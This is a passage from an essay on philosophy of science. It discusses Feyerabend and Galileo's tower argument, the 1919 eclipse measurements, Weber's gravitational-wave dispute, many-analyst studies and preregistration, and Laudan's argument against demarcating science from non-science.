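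This may mean only that scientists need judgement to apply the rules. "Discard faulty measurements" is a good rule, but an astronomer following it must still judge which of her photographs are faulty. Similarly, Popper's rules allow scientists to drop a well-tested hypothesis for a good reason, but scientists must judge whether a reason is good.

The rules of scientific method may also change over time. In 1784 Louis XVI of France appointed two commissions to investigate Franz Mesmer's claim that he could heal people with a force called animal magnetism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the commission that included Benjamin Franklin carried out perhaps the first controlled experiments in history. Lavoisier designed most of them so that people did not know whether they were receiving the real treatment or a sham. In one trial, a boy who was supposed to respond to a "magnetised"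 tree fainted beside an ordinary one. Hardly anyone had thought of keeping subjects unaware in this way before, and medical researchers now distrust many trials that lack this precaution. Scientists can discover better methods in much the way they discover facts, and medical researchers had good reason to adopt this one because they had learned that patients' expectations affect how they respond.

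The boldest interpretation is that science could have reached different results. With other people, instruments or politics, physicists might now accept different theories with equally good reason. This does not follow from the two milder claims. Similarly, juries need judgement and courts have changed their rules of evidence, but neither fact affects whether the defendant fired the gun.

### Galileo and the falling stone

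Feyerabend, who criticised both Lakatos and Kuhn, had at first supported Popper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*, discussions of quantum theory with the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in 1965 showed him how little general rules help with a specific research problem. In December 1967 he broke with Popper's school. He had already concluded that falsificationism works only within limits, and he now thought the same of every rule of method.

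In *Against Method*, first published in 1975, Feyerabend (1993) argued that for any rule, however sensible, there are circumstances in which scientists do better to ignore it or even do the opposite. His main example is Galileo's defence of Copernicus's claim that the Earth moves.

Galileo's opponents had a strong objection to the claim that the Earth moves, known as the tower argument. If the Earth turns eastward, a tower turns with it. A stone dropped from the top of a 55-metre tower in central Italy takes a little over three seconds to fall, and in that time the Earth's rotation would carry the tower more than a kilometre. The stone should therefore land far to the west of the tower. It lands at the foot instead, so they concluded that the Earth must be at rest.

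Galileo agreed that the stone appears to fall straight down, but he questioned two assumptions built into his opponents' description of what they saw. Feyerabend calls these assumptions "natural interpretations", ideas so closely tied to an observation that people do not notice they are relying on them. One was that we always notice real motion, so a stone that seems to fall straight down really does. The other was that an object left to itself comes to rest, so the stone would stop moving eastward once released.

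Galileo replaced the first assumption with the principle that we notice only motion we do not share. A character in his *Dialogue* imagines an artist drawing with a pen throughout a voyage from Venice to Alexandretta, in what is now Turkey. The pen's true path is one long, nearly smooth curve, but the artist sees only the landscapes and animals he has drawn, because the paper has made the same journey. Galileo replaced the second assumption with what Feyerabend calls circular inertia, the principle that a body moving round the Earth's centre without friction keeps moving at the same rate for ever. The falling stone therefore keeps up with the tower.

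According to Feyerabend, Galileo broke several respectable rules here. He kept a theory that conflicted with observation as everyone then described it, and not only in the case of the tower. By Galileo's own figures, Copernicus's theory implied that Mars should look sixty times as large when nearest the Earth as when farthest away, but to the naked eye it looked only four or five times as large. Galileo admired Copernicus for keeping the theory anyway. He also introduced his new principles ad hoc, to rescue the theory. And he replaced a theory that covered every kind of change, including growth and decay, with one that covered only movement from place to place, a loss that Lakatos's standard for replacing a theory would not allow. Finally, he used what Feyerabend calls propaganda, telling his readers that they had known the new principles all along and only needed reminding.

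The historian and philosopher Ernan McMullin saw nothing underhand in this. On his reading, Galileo pointed out that his opponents already ignored shared motion when they talked about ships, and asked how they could consistently refuse to do the same for the Earth. Feyerabend replied in a note that people can use one idea of motion on ships and another on land without contradicting themselves. They can, but McMullin's point still weakens the tower argument. If a stone dropped on a moving ship would also seem to fall straight down, a stone's straight fall beside a tower cannot show that the Earth is at rest.

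Galileo's principles were also less ad hoc than Feyerabend suggests, at least by Popper's standard, because people could test them on something other than the Earth. In the *Dialogue*, Galileo's spokesman says that a stone dropped from the mast of a moving ship will land at the foot of the mast, and admits that he has not tried it. In 1640 the French philosopher Pierre Gassendi tried it on a galley off Marseille, and the stone landed where Galileo had said it would. Circular inertia is wrong in general, because undisturbed bodies move in straight lines, but it is a very good approximation over the few seconds of a fall.

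### What Feyerabend's examples prove

A single case in which scientists made progress by breaking a rule is enough to refute the claim that they must always obey it. Feyerabend gave several such cases, and they are strong evidence against any definition of science as obedience to a fixed list of rules. If science required never defending a theory that conflicts with accepted observations, Copernicus and Galileo would not have been doing science.

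Feyerabend's examples do not show that rules are useless. "Do not drive through a red light" is a good rule even though an ambulance driver should sometimes break it. Feyerabend chose cases that turned out well, but to show that scientists would do better with fewer rules, he would also have to count the people who held on to a theory against the evidence and were wrong, such as the astronomers who kept looking for Vulcan. It is also unclear whether progress depended on breaking the rules, as he claimed, because showing this would require knowing what astronomers would have done if Galileo had been more cautious.

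Feyerabend admitted that his historical examples make his thesis plausible but do not establish it. His slogan "anything goes" has misled many readers. In the preface he denied that it was his principle and called it "the terrified exclamation of a rationalist who takes a closer look at history". He meant that someone who insists on a rule with no exceptions, and then looks at what successful scientists have done, will be left with only this empty rule.

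Feyerabend argued that if successful scientists share no procedure, calling a project unscientific is not a good reason to deny it money. Funders would have to examine each project in detail. This is sound as far as it goes, but it does not make all projects equally worth funding. The failed replications of cold fusion are the sort of detail he wanted funders to consider.

### The eclipse of 1919

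The test that Popper treated as a model shows how much judgement a test can involve. General relativity implies that the Sun's gravity bends passing starlight. A star seen at the Sun's edge should therefore appear about 1.75 arcseconds farther out than it does at night. If light instead falls as other matter does under Newton's law, the shift should be half that, about 0.87 arcseconds. In *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field*, Dyson, Eddington and Davidson (1920) reported an attempt to decide among these two values and no shift at all.

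Astronomers could photograph stars so near the Sun only during a total eclipse. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, sent Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson to Sobral in Brazil with two telescopes. The main one was an astrographic telescope, a wide-field instrument for mapping the sky, and the backup was a smaller telescope with a 4-inch lens. Arthur Eddington, an astronomer at Cambridge, took another astrographic telescope to Príncipe, an island off West Africa, where clouds spoiled all but two of his plates.

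The observers then had to compare the eclipse plates with photographs of the same stars at night. A slight change in a telescope's magnification also moves the images of stars outward, so they could mistake it for the effect of gravity. But gravity most affects the stars nearest the Sun, whereas a change in magnification most affects those farthest from the centre of the plate. With enough sharp images, astronomers can separate the two. The table gives the results in arcseconds, together with those of a remeasurement in 1979:

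| Telescope | Usable plates | Result in 1919 | Result in 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 7 | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.90 ± 0.11 |
| Príncipe, astrographic | 2 | 1.61 ± 0.45 | none (plates lost) |
| Sobral, astrographic | 16 | 0.93, or 1.52 on another assumption | 1.55 ± 0.34 |

The margins are in standard deviations. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors*, calculated them from the original report, which used a different measure of error. The 4-inch result is 1.3 standard deviations from Einstein's value and more than six from the Newtonian one. The Príncipe result also favours Einstein, but it is only 1.6 standard deviations from the Newtonian value, so by itself it would have done little to decide between the two.

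The first figure from the Sobral astrographic telescope, 0.93, was close to the Newtonian prediction, and the report gave it little weight. In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that the telescope's plates were about as good as the ones from Príncipe and that Eddington had been biased. He admired Einstein's theory, and as a pacifist he wanted British and German scientists to reconcile after the war. Later writers accused him of cheating.

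Kennefick (2009), in *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*, replied that Eddington's critics had accused the wrong man. Assistants at Greenwich measured the Sobral plates under Dyson's supervision. Dyson's handwriting appears at many key points in the surviving notes, and Eddington's does not appear at all. Dyson was also sceptical of general relativity, and in 1920 he wrote to a colleague that the result had been "contrary to my expectations".

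Dyson had reasons to distrust the astrographic plates. The stars were out of focus and streaky on some of them, which were developed soon after the eclipse. He reported this to the Royal Astronomical Society on 13 June, months before his assistants measured the stars' positions. They could use only one of the two coordinates. The figure of 0.93 depended on assuming that the telescope's magnification had changed during the eclipse. If the telescope had only lost focus, the same plates gave 1.52. Kennefick suspects that this influenced the decision, because the plates supported Newton only if its magnification had changed.

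In 1979 Geoffrey Harvey and E. D. Clements remeasured the Sobral plates with a modern machine. The astrographic plates gave a deflection of 1.55 arcseconds, about two standard deviations from the Newtonian value and well within one standard deviation of Einstein's. Kennefick allows that the agreement with Dyson's alternative figure could be a coincidence, but it is good evidence that the plates had not really supported Newton. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody also found a statistical mistake in Earman and Glymour's 1980 paper, which treated the scatter among the Sobral astrographic plates, 0.48 arcseconds, as the full uncertainty of the result. That leaves out any error common to all the plates, such as the one Dyson suspected. For Príncipe, the scatter was only 0.22 arcseconds, but the full uncertainty was 0.45.

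The charge of cheating is therefore unfounded, but nobody could have produced these results by following rules fixed in advance. Eddington first thought it too risky to work out his telescope's magnification from photographs of another part of the sky. With only five stars to measure, he did so anyway, and acknowledged "a change of view" in the report. Einstein's theory also predicted that lines in the spectrum of sunlight would shift slightly towards the red, but the report notes that an observer had looked for this shift without finding it. Dyson and colleagues concluded that Einstein's law of gravitation was right even if other parts of his theory had to change. Astronomers did not measure this shift unambiguously until the 1960s.

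Others could check these judgements, because the report included the measurements and offered prints of the photographs. The astronomers also recommended repeating the observation of light-bending. An American team did so at the eclipse of 1922 and agreed with the 1919 result. According to the physicist Clifford Will, quoted in Scientific American's *Did Researchers Cook Data from the First Test of General Relativity?*, the prediction was not really secure until astronomers tested it using quasars, which are distant sources of radio waves.

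### Weber and the experimenters' regress

Dyson knew roughly what a working telescope should do, because astronomers had used telescopes on stars for centuries. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, had no comparable experience to draw on when he tried to detect gravitational waves. These are tiny ripples in space that general relativity predicts, and nobody had observed one. Weber hung up large aluminium bars and looked for moments when two of them, about a thousand kilometres apart, vibrated at the same time. In 1969 he announced that he had found some. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing.

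In 1972, at the height of the dispute, the British sociologist Harry Collins held eight interviews about it at laboratories in Britain and America (Collins 2016, *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*). He published his analysis in 1975 and later named its main argument the experimenters' regress (Collins 2016, *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*).

The argument starts from the question of whether detectable gravitational waves are reaching the Earth. To find out, physicists need a good detector, meaning one that gives the right result, but they don't know whether the right result is to find waves until they have answered that question. If a critic's detector finds nothing, Weber can call it a poor detector, and the critic can say the same of Weber's if it finds something. Repeating the experiment doesn't help, because both sides will also disagree about which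 repetitions were competent. Collins concluded that physicists escape this circle only by reaching an agreement. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, describes this agreement as "essentially external to experimental procedures".

Allan Franklin, an American physicist and philosopher, replied that physicists had other ways to check a detector. One is calibration, which means feeding an instrument a known signal to see whether it responds. Weber's critics gave their bars small electrical pulses of known energy and detected them. This gave them some reason to think they would have noticed waves as strong as those Weber reported.

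Other checks concerned Weber's own analysis. He once reported coincidences between his detector and another group's, but the two groups had recorded their data by different clocks, and the signals he had matched were actually about four hours apart. No single wave could have caused them. According to an account in Nautilus, critics also questioned whether his apparatus could produce coincidences as narrow as he reported, and by 1975 physicists agreed that he had not substantiated his claim.

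The mistake with the clocks is the best evidence against the regress. A physicist can recognise it without having any opinion on whether gravitational waves exist. It shows that Weber's procedure could find coincidences where there were none, which is a non-circular reason to doubt his claim to have detected waves. It doesn't show that the critics would have detected waves if there had been any. They needed calibration for that, and Collins has a better case here, because the calibration used electrical pulses rather than gravitational waves. According to a Cardiff University summary of his fieldwork, Weber could have defended his claim for longer if he had refused to accept the electrical test.

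Weber could have refused without contradicting himself, but as with Duhem's problem, consistency would not have made the refusal reasonable. He would have had to explain why a bar that responds to a small push of one kind should ignore an equally strong push of another. Franklin also says, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, that the gravitational-wave experiments were "not at all typical" of physics. Collins himself had studied scientists trying to copy a laser, and they were never in doubt about whether they had a working one.

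In September 2015 the two detectors of the American observatory LIGO recorded a gravitational wave from a pair of colliding black holes. To find out how often noise alone would produce such a match, the physicists shifted one detector's data in time relative to the other's and counted the accidental coincidences. They were deliberately comparing data from different times, which Weber had done by mistake.

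### Could science have reached other results?

If agreement among physicists ended the dispute over Weber's bars, a different group might have agreed on something else. The sociologist Andrew Pickering argued in *Constructing Quarks* (1984) that particle physicists could have developed a successful physics without quarks. Feyerabend thought there can be "many different kinds of science", because people from different backgrounds approach the world differently and learn different things about it. He mentioned the Cahuilla of southern California, who knew sixty kinds of edible plants in a desert where a few white families later barely survived.

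That example shows that what people study depends on their needs, money and interests, but it does not show that their answers do. The Cahuilla knew things about those plants that university botanists did not, but a botanist could accept all of them without giving up any botany. To show that the answers depend on people's needs, money and interests too, one would need two bodies of knowledge that contradict each other about the same subject and succeed equally well. Nobody has produced such a rival to the mature parts of physics and chemistry.

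Some evidence also counts against the bolder claim. Adams and Le Verrier calculated the position of Neptune separately, and Scheele and Priestley separately discovered oxygen. These cases are weak evidence, since each pair had a similar education. The later history of the eclipse test is stronger evidence. If clouds had covered Sobral in 1919, the expeditions would have had only Eddington's two plates, and general relativity might have won acceptance more slowly. But the 1922 eclipse and the radio measurements would still have given the same deflection. Chance can affect when scientists reach a result and who gets the credit without affecting what they eventually find.

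This reassurance holds only if someone repeats the work. In fields where researchers rarely repeat studies, a result that depends on one person's choices may stay in the literature for a long time.

### One set of data and many analysts

Readers of the eclipse report could see that a different assumption changed one result from 0.93 to 1.52. Most scientific papers report only one main analysis, so readers cannot tell how much the authors' choices affected the result. Some researchers have tried to find out by giving many teams the same data to analyze.

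In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Every team had the same records for about 2,000 players in the top English, French, German and Spanish leagues, but each chose its own statistical model and which other factors to account for, such as a player's position. The teams reported their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for dark-skinned players.

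The answers ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce, and nine did not. No team found a significant difference in the other direction. The teams used 21 different combinations of additional variables. Their expertise, their prior expectations and colleagues' ratings of the quality of the analyses did not readily explain the spread.

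A larger study in biology found a similar spread. In *Same Data, Different Analysts*, Elliot Gould, Hannah Fraser, Timothy Parker and colleagues (2025) recruited 174 teams, some to analyse whether blue tit nestlings grow less when they have more siblings in the nest, and others whether grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. Most of the 141 usable blue tit results pointed towards slower growth, but the estimates ranged from a large effect to none, and a few pointed the other way. The average effect of grass cover on eucalyptus seedlings was close to zero, yet about a third of the 85 results were statistically significant, in both directions.

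These studies show that competent people can follow the accepted rules of statistics and still disagree, but not that data can support any conclusion. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Balazs Aczel, Barnabas Szaszi and colleagues (2026) had at least five analysts re-examine one claim from each of 100 published studies. Of the new analyses, 34 per cent found nearly the same size of effect as the original, but 74 per cent reached the same conclusion and 2 per cent reached the opposite one. All three projects dealt with noisy data about people, animals or plants. Analysts have less room to disagree when an effect is large and researchers can isolate it in a laboratory.

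### Deciding in advance

Freedom to choose an analysis is more dangerous when researchers can see the results first. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and a researcher tests it on twenty unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If she gets one and reports only that outcome, readers will think the treatment has an effect.

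Preregistration is an attempt to make researchers follow methodological rules. Before collecting or examining the data, they deposit a dated plan of what they expect to find, how much data they will collect and how they will analyse it. Readers can then compare the plan with the paper. Some journals also offer registered reports, in which they review the plan and agree to publish the study whatever the results.

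This seems to make a large difference. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) found that 96 per cent of ordinary psychology papers in their sample supported the first hypothesis they tested, compared with 44 per cent of registered reports. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt. But it is hard to believe that the hypotheses in ordinary papers are right 96 per cent of the time.

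Preregistration does not help researchers choose the best plan. If one of the 29 teams that analysed the football data had registered its analysis in advance, readers would know that it had not picked the analysis to suit the result, but they would not know that the other 28 would have got different answers. Researchers also cannot foresee every problem, such as the clouds over Príncipe. Eddington would have had to depart from a preregistered plan and say so, which is close to what he did.

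There are also good reasons to let data suggest theories. Chen (2025), in *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing*, uses a simple model to compare researchers who choose an idea before seeing the data with researchers who choose one afterwards. Suppose there are 100 ideas whose true quality averages zero with a standard deviation of one, and that measuring an idea adds a random error with the same standard deviation. The highest-scoring idea will have an average measured quality of about 3.5 but an average true quality of only about 1.8. The score greatly overstates how good the idea is, but the idea is still much better on average than one chosen without the data, whose true quality averages zero.

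Chen concludes that theorising after seeing the data is usually best in economics, where there are now enormous datasets. Whether this approach is best depends on the researcher's goal. A researcher looking for a promising drug should use all the data she has, but to learn how well the drug works she needs new data that did not influence the choice, and a plan made in advance helps. Chen also assumes that others will eventually test the chosen idea on new data, so the model does not justify fitting a theory to the facts and stopping there.

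### A rule for public argument

Michael Strevens, a philosopher at New York University, thinks Popper and Kuhn both looked for the method in the wrong place. In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), he agrees with Feyerabend and the sociologists that scientists' private reasoning follows no common rules. Scientists disagree about which theories are plausible and which instruments to trust, and ambition or taste may influence them. But he argues that since the seventeenth century they have accepted one rule for public argument, which he calls the iron rule: they must try to settle their disagreements by empirical tests. To test two hypotheses against each other, they look for an observation that one can explain and the other cannot, given each hypothesis's auxiliary assumptions.

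The rule applies to journals and other official communications. A physicist may believe a theory because it is beautiful or because it suits her religion, but she may not offer this as evidence in a paper. In 1952, for example, the physicist Max Born wrote to Einstein that new measurements of light-bending seemed to disagree with Einstein's formula. Feyerabend reports that Einstein answered that his equations "would still be convincing" even if nobody had known of the effect. Einstein could say this in a letter, but Dyson, writing for the Royal Society, had to discuss star images, temperatures and errors of measurement, and whether Eddington found the theory beautiful was irrelevant.

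Strevens admits that this is somewhat unreasonable, since the beauty of a theory or a good philosophical argument might be a real guide to the truth. He thinks science began so late because earlier thinkers saw no reason to ignore arguments they considered good. The benefit is that scientists have to keep measuring, often for years and to many decimal places, because they are not allowed to win a dispute in any other way. In time they collect enough evidence to overcome their differences about what is plausible.

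Strevens's account explains better than Popper's how biased people can produce reliable results. It also fits the disputes over the eclipse and Weber's bars, where both sides argued about instruments and data. But scientists do not follow the rule as strictly as Strevens suggests. Physicists often praise a theory's simplicity in print, and simplicity is one of Kuhn's five values. Strevens can reply that physicists cite simplicity to explain why a theory is worth testing, and don't count it as a successful test. That is plausible for most physics, but the two are hard to separate in fields where tests are not yet possible.

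The iron rule is also too broad to define science by itself. Carlson's astrological advisers followed it when they agreed to his experiment, but that did not make astrology a science.

### Defining science by its method

Anyone who defines science by its method has to decide how specific to be. A detailed list of procedures is easy to check, but it will exclude good work. Astronomers cannot experiment on stars, Galileo did not wait for the evidence to support his views, and a requirement to preregister would rule out nearly all science done before this century. A general requirement, such as Strevens's rule, covers all these cases because it specifies very little about procedure, but people outside science can meet it too.

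A general requirement may still be useful as a necessary condition. It excludes people who will not let any observation count against their claims, and it does not depend on the fashions of a particular period or laboratory. Bárdos and Tuboly conclude that demarcation should concentrate on people's attitudes rather than look for a rigid method. This criterion is easy to apply to the creationist with his ready-made evasions, but harder to apply to Weber, who answered his critics for years without convincing them. To decide whether he was open to criticism or merely stubborn, an outsider would have to understand the physics well enough to judge his answers.

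## Did Laudan show that no criterion can work?

Definitions of science by its method tend to be either so detailed that they exclude good science or so general that they include much that isn't science. Laudan thought every kind of demarcation criterion had failed in some such way. He published *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* soon after a federal judge in Arkansas relied partly on falsifiability to keep creation science out of schools. Laudan agreed that creation science didn't belong there but rejected the judge's reasoning. According to Bárdos and Tuboly, his paper influenced the philosophy of science for decades. Many philosophers came to think that historians and sociologists could describe where people had drawn the boundary of science, but that philosophers had little to say about where it ought to be.

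His argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A criterion must agree with our clear cases of science and non-science.
2. It must identify an epistemic difference, one that gives science better support than non-science.
3. It must state conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for being scientific.
4. Every criterion that philosophers have proposed fails at least one of these demands.
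5. The sciences differ so much in how well they support their claims that they seem to share no epistemic feature that sets them apart.
6. Therefore the search for a criterion is probably futile.

### Must one condition do both jobs?

Laudan based the third premise on the fact that a condition that is only necessary can exclude things but not include them, while one that is only sufficient can include things but not exclude them. If making testable claims were necessary but not sufficient for being a science, for example, we could say only that physics might be a science. We would have to say the same of the Swiss writer Erich von Däniken's theory that aliens played a major role in ancient history, since, as Bárdos and Tuboly note, it makes testable claims about who built structures such as the pyramids. Laudan concluded that we need conditions that are both necessary and sufficient to say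 that one thing is scientific and another is not.

Lutz (2011) showed in *On an Allegedly Essential Feature of Criteria for the Demarcation of Science* that this does not follow. We need a sufficient condition and a necessary one, but they can be different. For example, suppose we agree that everyone under 10 is a child and that every child is under 18. We can then say that a six-year-old is a child and a forty-year-old is not, although we have not decided about a fourteen-year-old.

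In symbols, let *S*(*x*) mean that *x* is a science. Lutz's criterion has the form

*φ*(*x*) → *S*(*x*) and *S*(*x*) → *ψ*(*x*),

where *φ* is the sufficient condition and *ψ* the necessary one. Anything that meets *φ* must also meet *ψ*, or the criterion would count it both as a science and as not one. Laudan's demand amounts to requiring the converse too, so that nothing lies between the two conditions. His own example does not need this. To say that evolutionary theory is science and creation science is not, we need only show that evolutionary theory meets *φ* and that creation science fails *ψ*.

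Lutz then argued that Laudan's own remarks suggest that such a criterion exists. Laudan wrote that "in most cases" the proposed criteria are not plausible even as necessary conditions, which suggests that a few are. Laudan also thought people largely agree about the clear cases of science, so Lutz argued that a list of those cases would provide a sufficient condition. This part of his argument is weaker, because a list of accepted sciences does not identify what is epistemically special about them. Lutz answered that an epistemic feature shared by the clear cases could replace the list, but Laudan doubted that they share one. Lutz therefore refuted the demand for a single set of conditions, but he did not show that anyone has found the two conditions he needs.

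Pigliucci, in *The Demarcation Problem*, objects to the same demand for a different reason. He accepts that a criterion should fit most clear cases and identify an epistemic difference, but points out that complex concepts rarely have strict definitions. His examples include games, which the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought no definition could capture, and biological species. Biologists have disagreed for centuries about how to define a species. A definition based on interbreeding works for mammals but not for bacteria, which reproduce by dividing. Biologists can still tell a lion from a tiger without an agreed definition, and a strict definition of science may be just as unnecessary.

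Pigliucci also claims that if we can recognise a difference between evolutionary biology and creationism, there must be demarcation criteria, however elusive. Laudan could reply that the difference we recognise is in the evidence, which is far better for evolutionary biology. He never denied this, and recognising it does not require a special category called science.

Fillion (2020), in *Discussion of “The Demise of the Demarcation Problem” (1983) by Larry Laudan*, asks whether Laudan confused a definition with a criterion. A doctor can use a blood test to diagnose measles even though the test does not define the disease, and the test is useful even if some results are inconclusive. Similarly, a criterion could be a reliable sign that something is scientific without being a full account of science.

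### Crank claims and mitre joints

Laudan's best-known objection to falsifiability is that it counts every crank claim that could be proved wrong as scientific. He listed about twenty groups, among them flat-Earthers and water diviners, who would all be scientists by this standard if they named an observation that would change their minds. Bárdos and Tuboly illustrate the problem with the orgone box, which the psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich developed in the 1930s to collect a supposed life energy. Reich's theory implies that sick people who sit in the box will get better. If they do not, the theory is false, but it still counts as scientific because it was falsifiable. Laudan called criteria of this kind a "toothless wonder", because a doctrine that fails its tests must have been testable.

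Being scientific might instead be a matter of degree, with physics more testable than astrology. Laudan objected that Popper's theory of testability can compare two theories only when one implies the other. He overlooked Popper's other measure, the number of measurements needed to contradict a hypothesis, but it would not help much here, because astrologers have no equation whose adjustable numbers we could count. Laudan's better objection is that even if relativity is more testable than astrology, it doesn't follow that we have more reason to believe it, since a claim can be highly testable and false, as "the Earth is flat" is.

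Before the twentieth century, calling a theory scientific usually meant that it deserved belief. Laudan complained that the Vienna Circle and Popper had abandoned this meaning. They asked whether a theory could be tested, not how well it had done in tests, so they had to argue that the doctrines they disliked were untestable. Laudan thought that such doctrines more often can be tested and have failed.

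Laudan objected that requiring a theory to be well tested would admit claims that nobody calls science, such as that Francis Bacon did not write Shakespeare's plays or that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint. It would also exclude much of what scientists write, since proposing a conjecture that nobody has tested yet is still doing science. He thought progress was no better as a criterion, because literary critics and military strategists can say they know more than they did a century ago, and human anatomy may have made little or no progress between 1900 and 1920.

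Boudry (2013), in *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error*, argues that Laudan confused what Boudry calls territorial and normative demarcation. Territorial demarcation divides inquiry among disciplines such as physics, history, philosophy and carpentry, while normative demarcation separates claims we should accept from claims that only appear to have support. The claims about Bacon and the mitre joint are a problem only for territorial demarcation. If both are well supported, a normative criterion ought to admit them. Boudry says Laudan was inconsistent, because he rejected falsifiability for admitting bad claims and then rejected being well tested for admitting good ones.

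Boudry is right about this, and it is the most serious flaw in Laudan's case. Laudan set out to separate science from all non-science, so his examples do refute a criterion meant for that purpose. But they give no reason to stop distinguishing geology from flat-Earth theory. *Pluralism and the Problems of Demarcation* similarly argues that different demarcation questions can have answers even if no single criterion answers them all.

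Boudry proposes to strengthen the falsifiability criterion by adding Popper's idea of corroboration, so that a theory must also have survived repeated attempts to refute it. This excludes the orgone box and young-Earth creationism, but it also excludes the physicist's new conjecture, as Laudan had pointed out. Hansson's definition of pseudoscience avoids that result because it applies only when the main supporters of a doctrine present it as reliable knowledge. A physicist who says that nobody has tested her idea yet is not presenting it as reliable knowledge.

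### The doctrine and its defenders

In *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, Laudan criticizes Popper's logical condition of falsifiability but does not address the methodological rules Popper added to it. *Problems with Popper* (Whiting, 2012) quotes a passage in which Popper said more precisely that scientists must be able to test statements systematically, "in accordance with a 'methodological decision'". Flat-Earthers fail the full criterion because they break the rule that people must accept refutations.

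Laudan argued against using people's behaviour to separate science from non-science. In 1982 he wrote that calling creationism unfalsifiable "egregiously confuses doctrines with the proponents of those doctrines". A creationist may refuse to give up the claim that the Earth is a few thousand years old, but geologists can still test it.

Boudry replies that we often cannot separate a pseudoscientific theory from the way people defend it. Some parapsychologists, who study alleged powers such as telepathy, say that sceptical observers disturb these powers. When an experiment fails and a parapsychologist blames a sceptic in the room, he may be making an excuse or applying his theory. Boudry concludes that we have to study the movement as well as its statements.

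For Popper's purposes we may not need to separate a theory from the conduct of its defenders. Suppose a parapsychologist blames every failure on the presence of sceptics. If the theory itself allows that explanation, it is not falsifiable. If it doesn't, the parapsychologist is protecting it from refutation and breaking Popper's rules. He fails the full criterion either way, unless he tests the excuse independently, for instance by varying who is in the room without telling the participants. Laudan's distinction is more useful for simple claims, such as those about the age of the Earth, which anyone can evaluate without knowing who believes them.

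Laudan still has a good question about why good behaviour should make a belief more credible. He granted that willingness to change one's mind is commendable, but doubted that it shows whether a belief is well founded. *A Critique of Popper's Views on Scientific Method* makes a similar point against Popper, who gave no reason to think that his rules serve the aims of science better than other rules would. A partial answer is that we depend on people to report their own failures. If a group never accepts an unfavourable result, its favourable results are poor evidence, because the group would have reported much the same if its theory were false.

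### Past failure and the variety of science

The history of failed criteria is weak evidence that none is possible. Mathematicians failed for about two thousand years to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses, and in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that it cannot be done. They also failed for more than 350 years to prove Fermat's last theorem, and then Andrew Wiles proved it. Nobody could have told from the failures alone which problem had a solution. Pigliucci adds that philosophers learned something from each failed criterion, as scientists do from a refuted theory. The failure of the Vienna Circle's criterion, for example, showed that a theory of meaning would not separate science from metaphysics.

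Laudan wrote that he would not "pretend to be able to prove" that no criterion is conceivable. But he did offer an explanation for why past criteria had failed. Some scientific theories are well tested and others are not. Some have predicted surprising phenomena, while others have made few such predictions or none. Some are ad hoc. If the sciences have no epistemic feature in common, that would explain why nobody has found one.

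These differences rule out the features Laudan mentioned, at least as marks of every scientific theory, but not features he did not mention or features of whole fields. A field can contain both well-tested theories and wild guesses, and its members can still treat them alike by reporting which is which and giving up guesses that fail. Laudan did not examine this possibility, so he had some grounds for saying that the search was probably futile, but not for his stronger claim that the demarcation problem is "spurious". Laudan wanted especially compelling arguments for any criterion because so much depends on it in practice, and Lutz fairly points out that this is also a reason to want compelling arguments before giving up the search.

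Some of Laudan's successors have claimed more than he did. In *The Pseudo-Demarcation of 'Pseudoscience'*, Molesworth (2019) argues that the meaning of the terms and the nature of the topic make it impossible to demarcate pseudoscience.

Many philosophers of science seem to agree that nobody has found a working criterion so far. For *Whose Nature of Science?*, Alters (1997) surveyed 210 members of the Philosophy of Science Association to find out whether they accept what science educators teach about the nature of science. All held a doctorate and a philosophy post in the United States at the rank of assistant professor or above. He received 187 replies, 176 of them usable. Bárdos and Tuboly report that 89 percent of these philosophers thought science has no universal demarcation criterion.

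The high response rate makes it unlikely that only people with strong opinions answered. However, Alters asked whether anyone had *found* a universal criterion for separating science from non-science. Philosophers would have had to answer no even if they expected to find one soon, thought that different sciences need different criteria, or thought that we can separate science from pseudoscience but not from all other non-science. The answers are good evidence that no proposal had convinced American specialists by the 1990s, but they do not show that most of them agreed with Laudan that the search should end.

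Other parts of the survey need more caution. Alters first asked a pilot group which of 39 common statements about science would divide philosophers, and he used the 15 that at least half the group picked. The final survey was therefore bound to find more disagreement about the nature of science than a random selection of statements would have. *The nature of science* (Eflin, Glennan and Reisch, 1999) criticised both the survey's methods and its assumptions.

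### Judging claims one at a time

Laudan thought that some claims are better than others. He proposed that we drop words such as "pseudo-science" and "unscientific" and ask how well evidence and reasoning support each claim. Whether the claim is scientific would be "altogether irrelevant". An insurer deciding whether to pay for a remedy would look at the trials of that remedy and would not need to ask whether its sellers are doing science.

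Laudan's advice to concentrate on the evidence for particular claims is good whenever someone has the time and knowledge to follow it, and even Boudry agrees with it. Calling a claim scientific or unscientific is not evidence for or against it. Laudan was also right that a claim about joinery can have better support than a claim in cosmology.

Laudan proposed asking whether a claim is well supported instead of whether it is scientific, but he admitted that we have no satisfactory general account of when a claim is well tested. If the lack of an agreed criterion is a reason to stop asking what is scientific, it is also a reason to stop asking what is well supported. Laudan could correctly reply that we can often recognise good evidence without a general account of it, but a defender of demarcation can also say that we can often recognise science without a general criterion.

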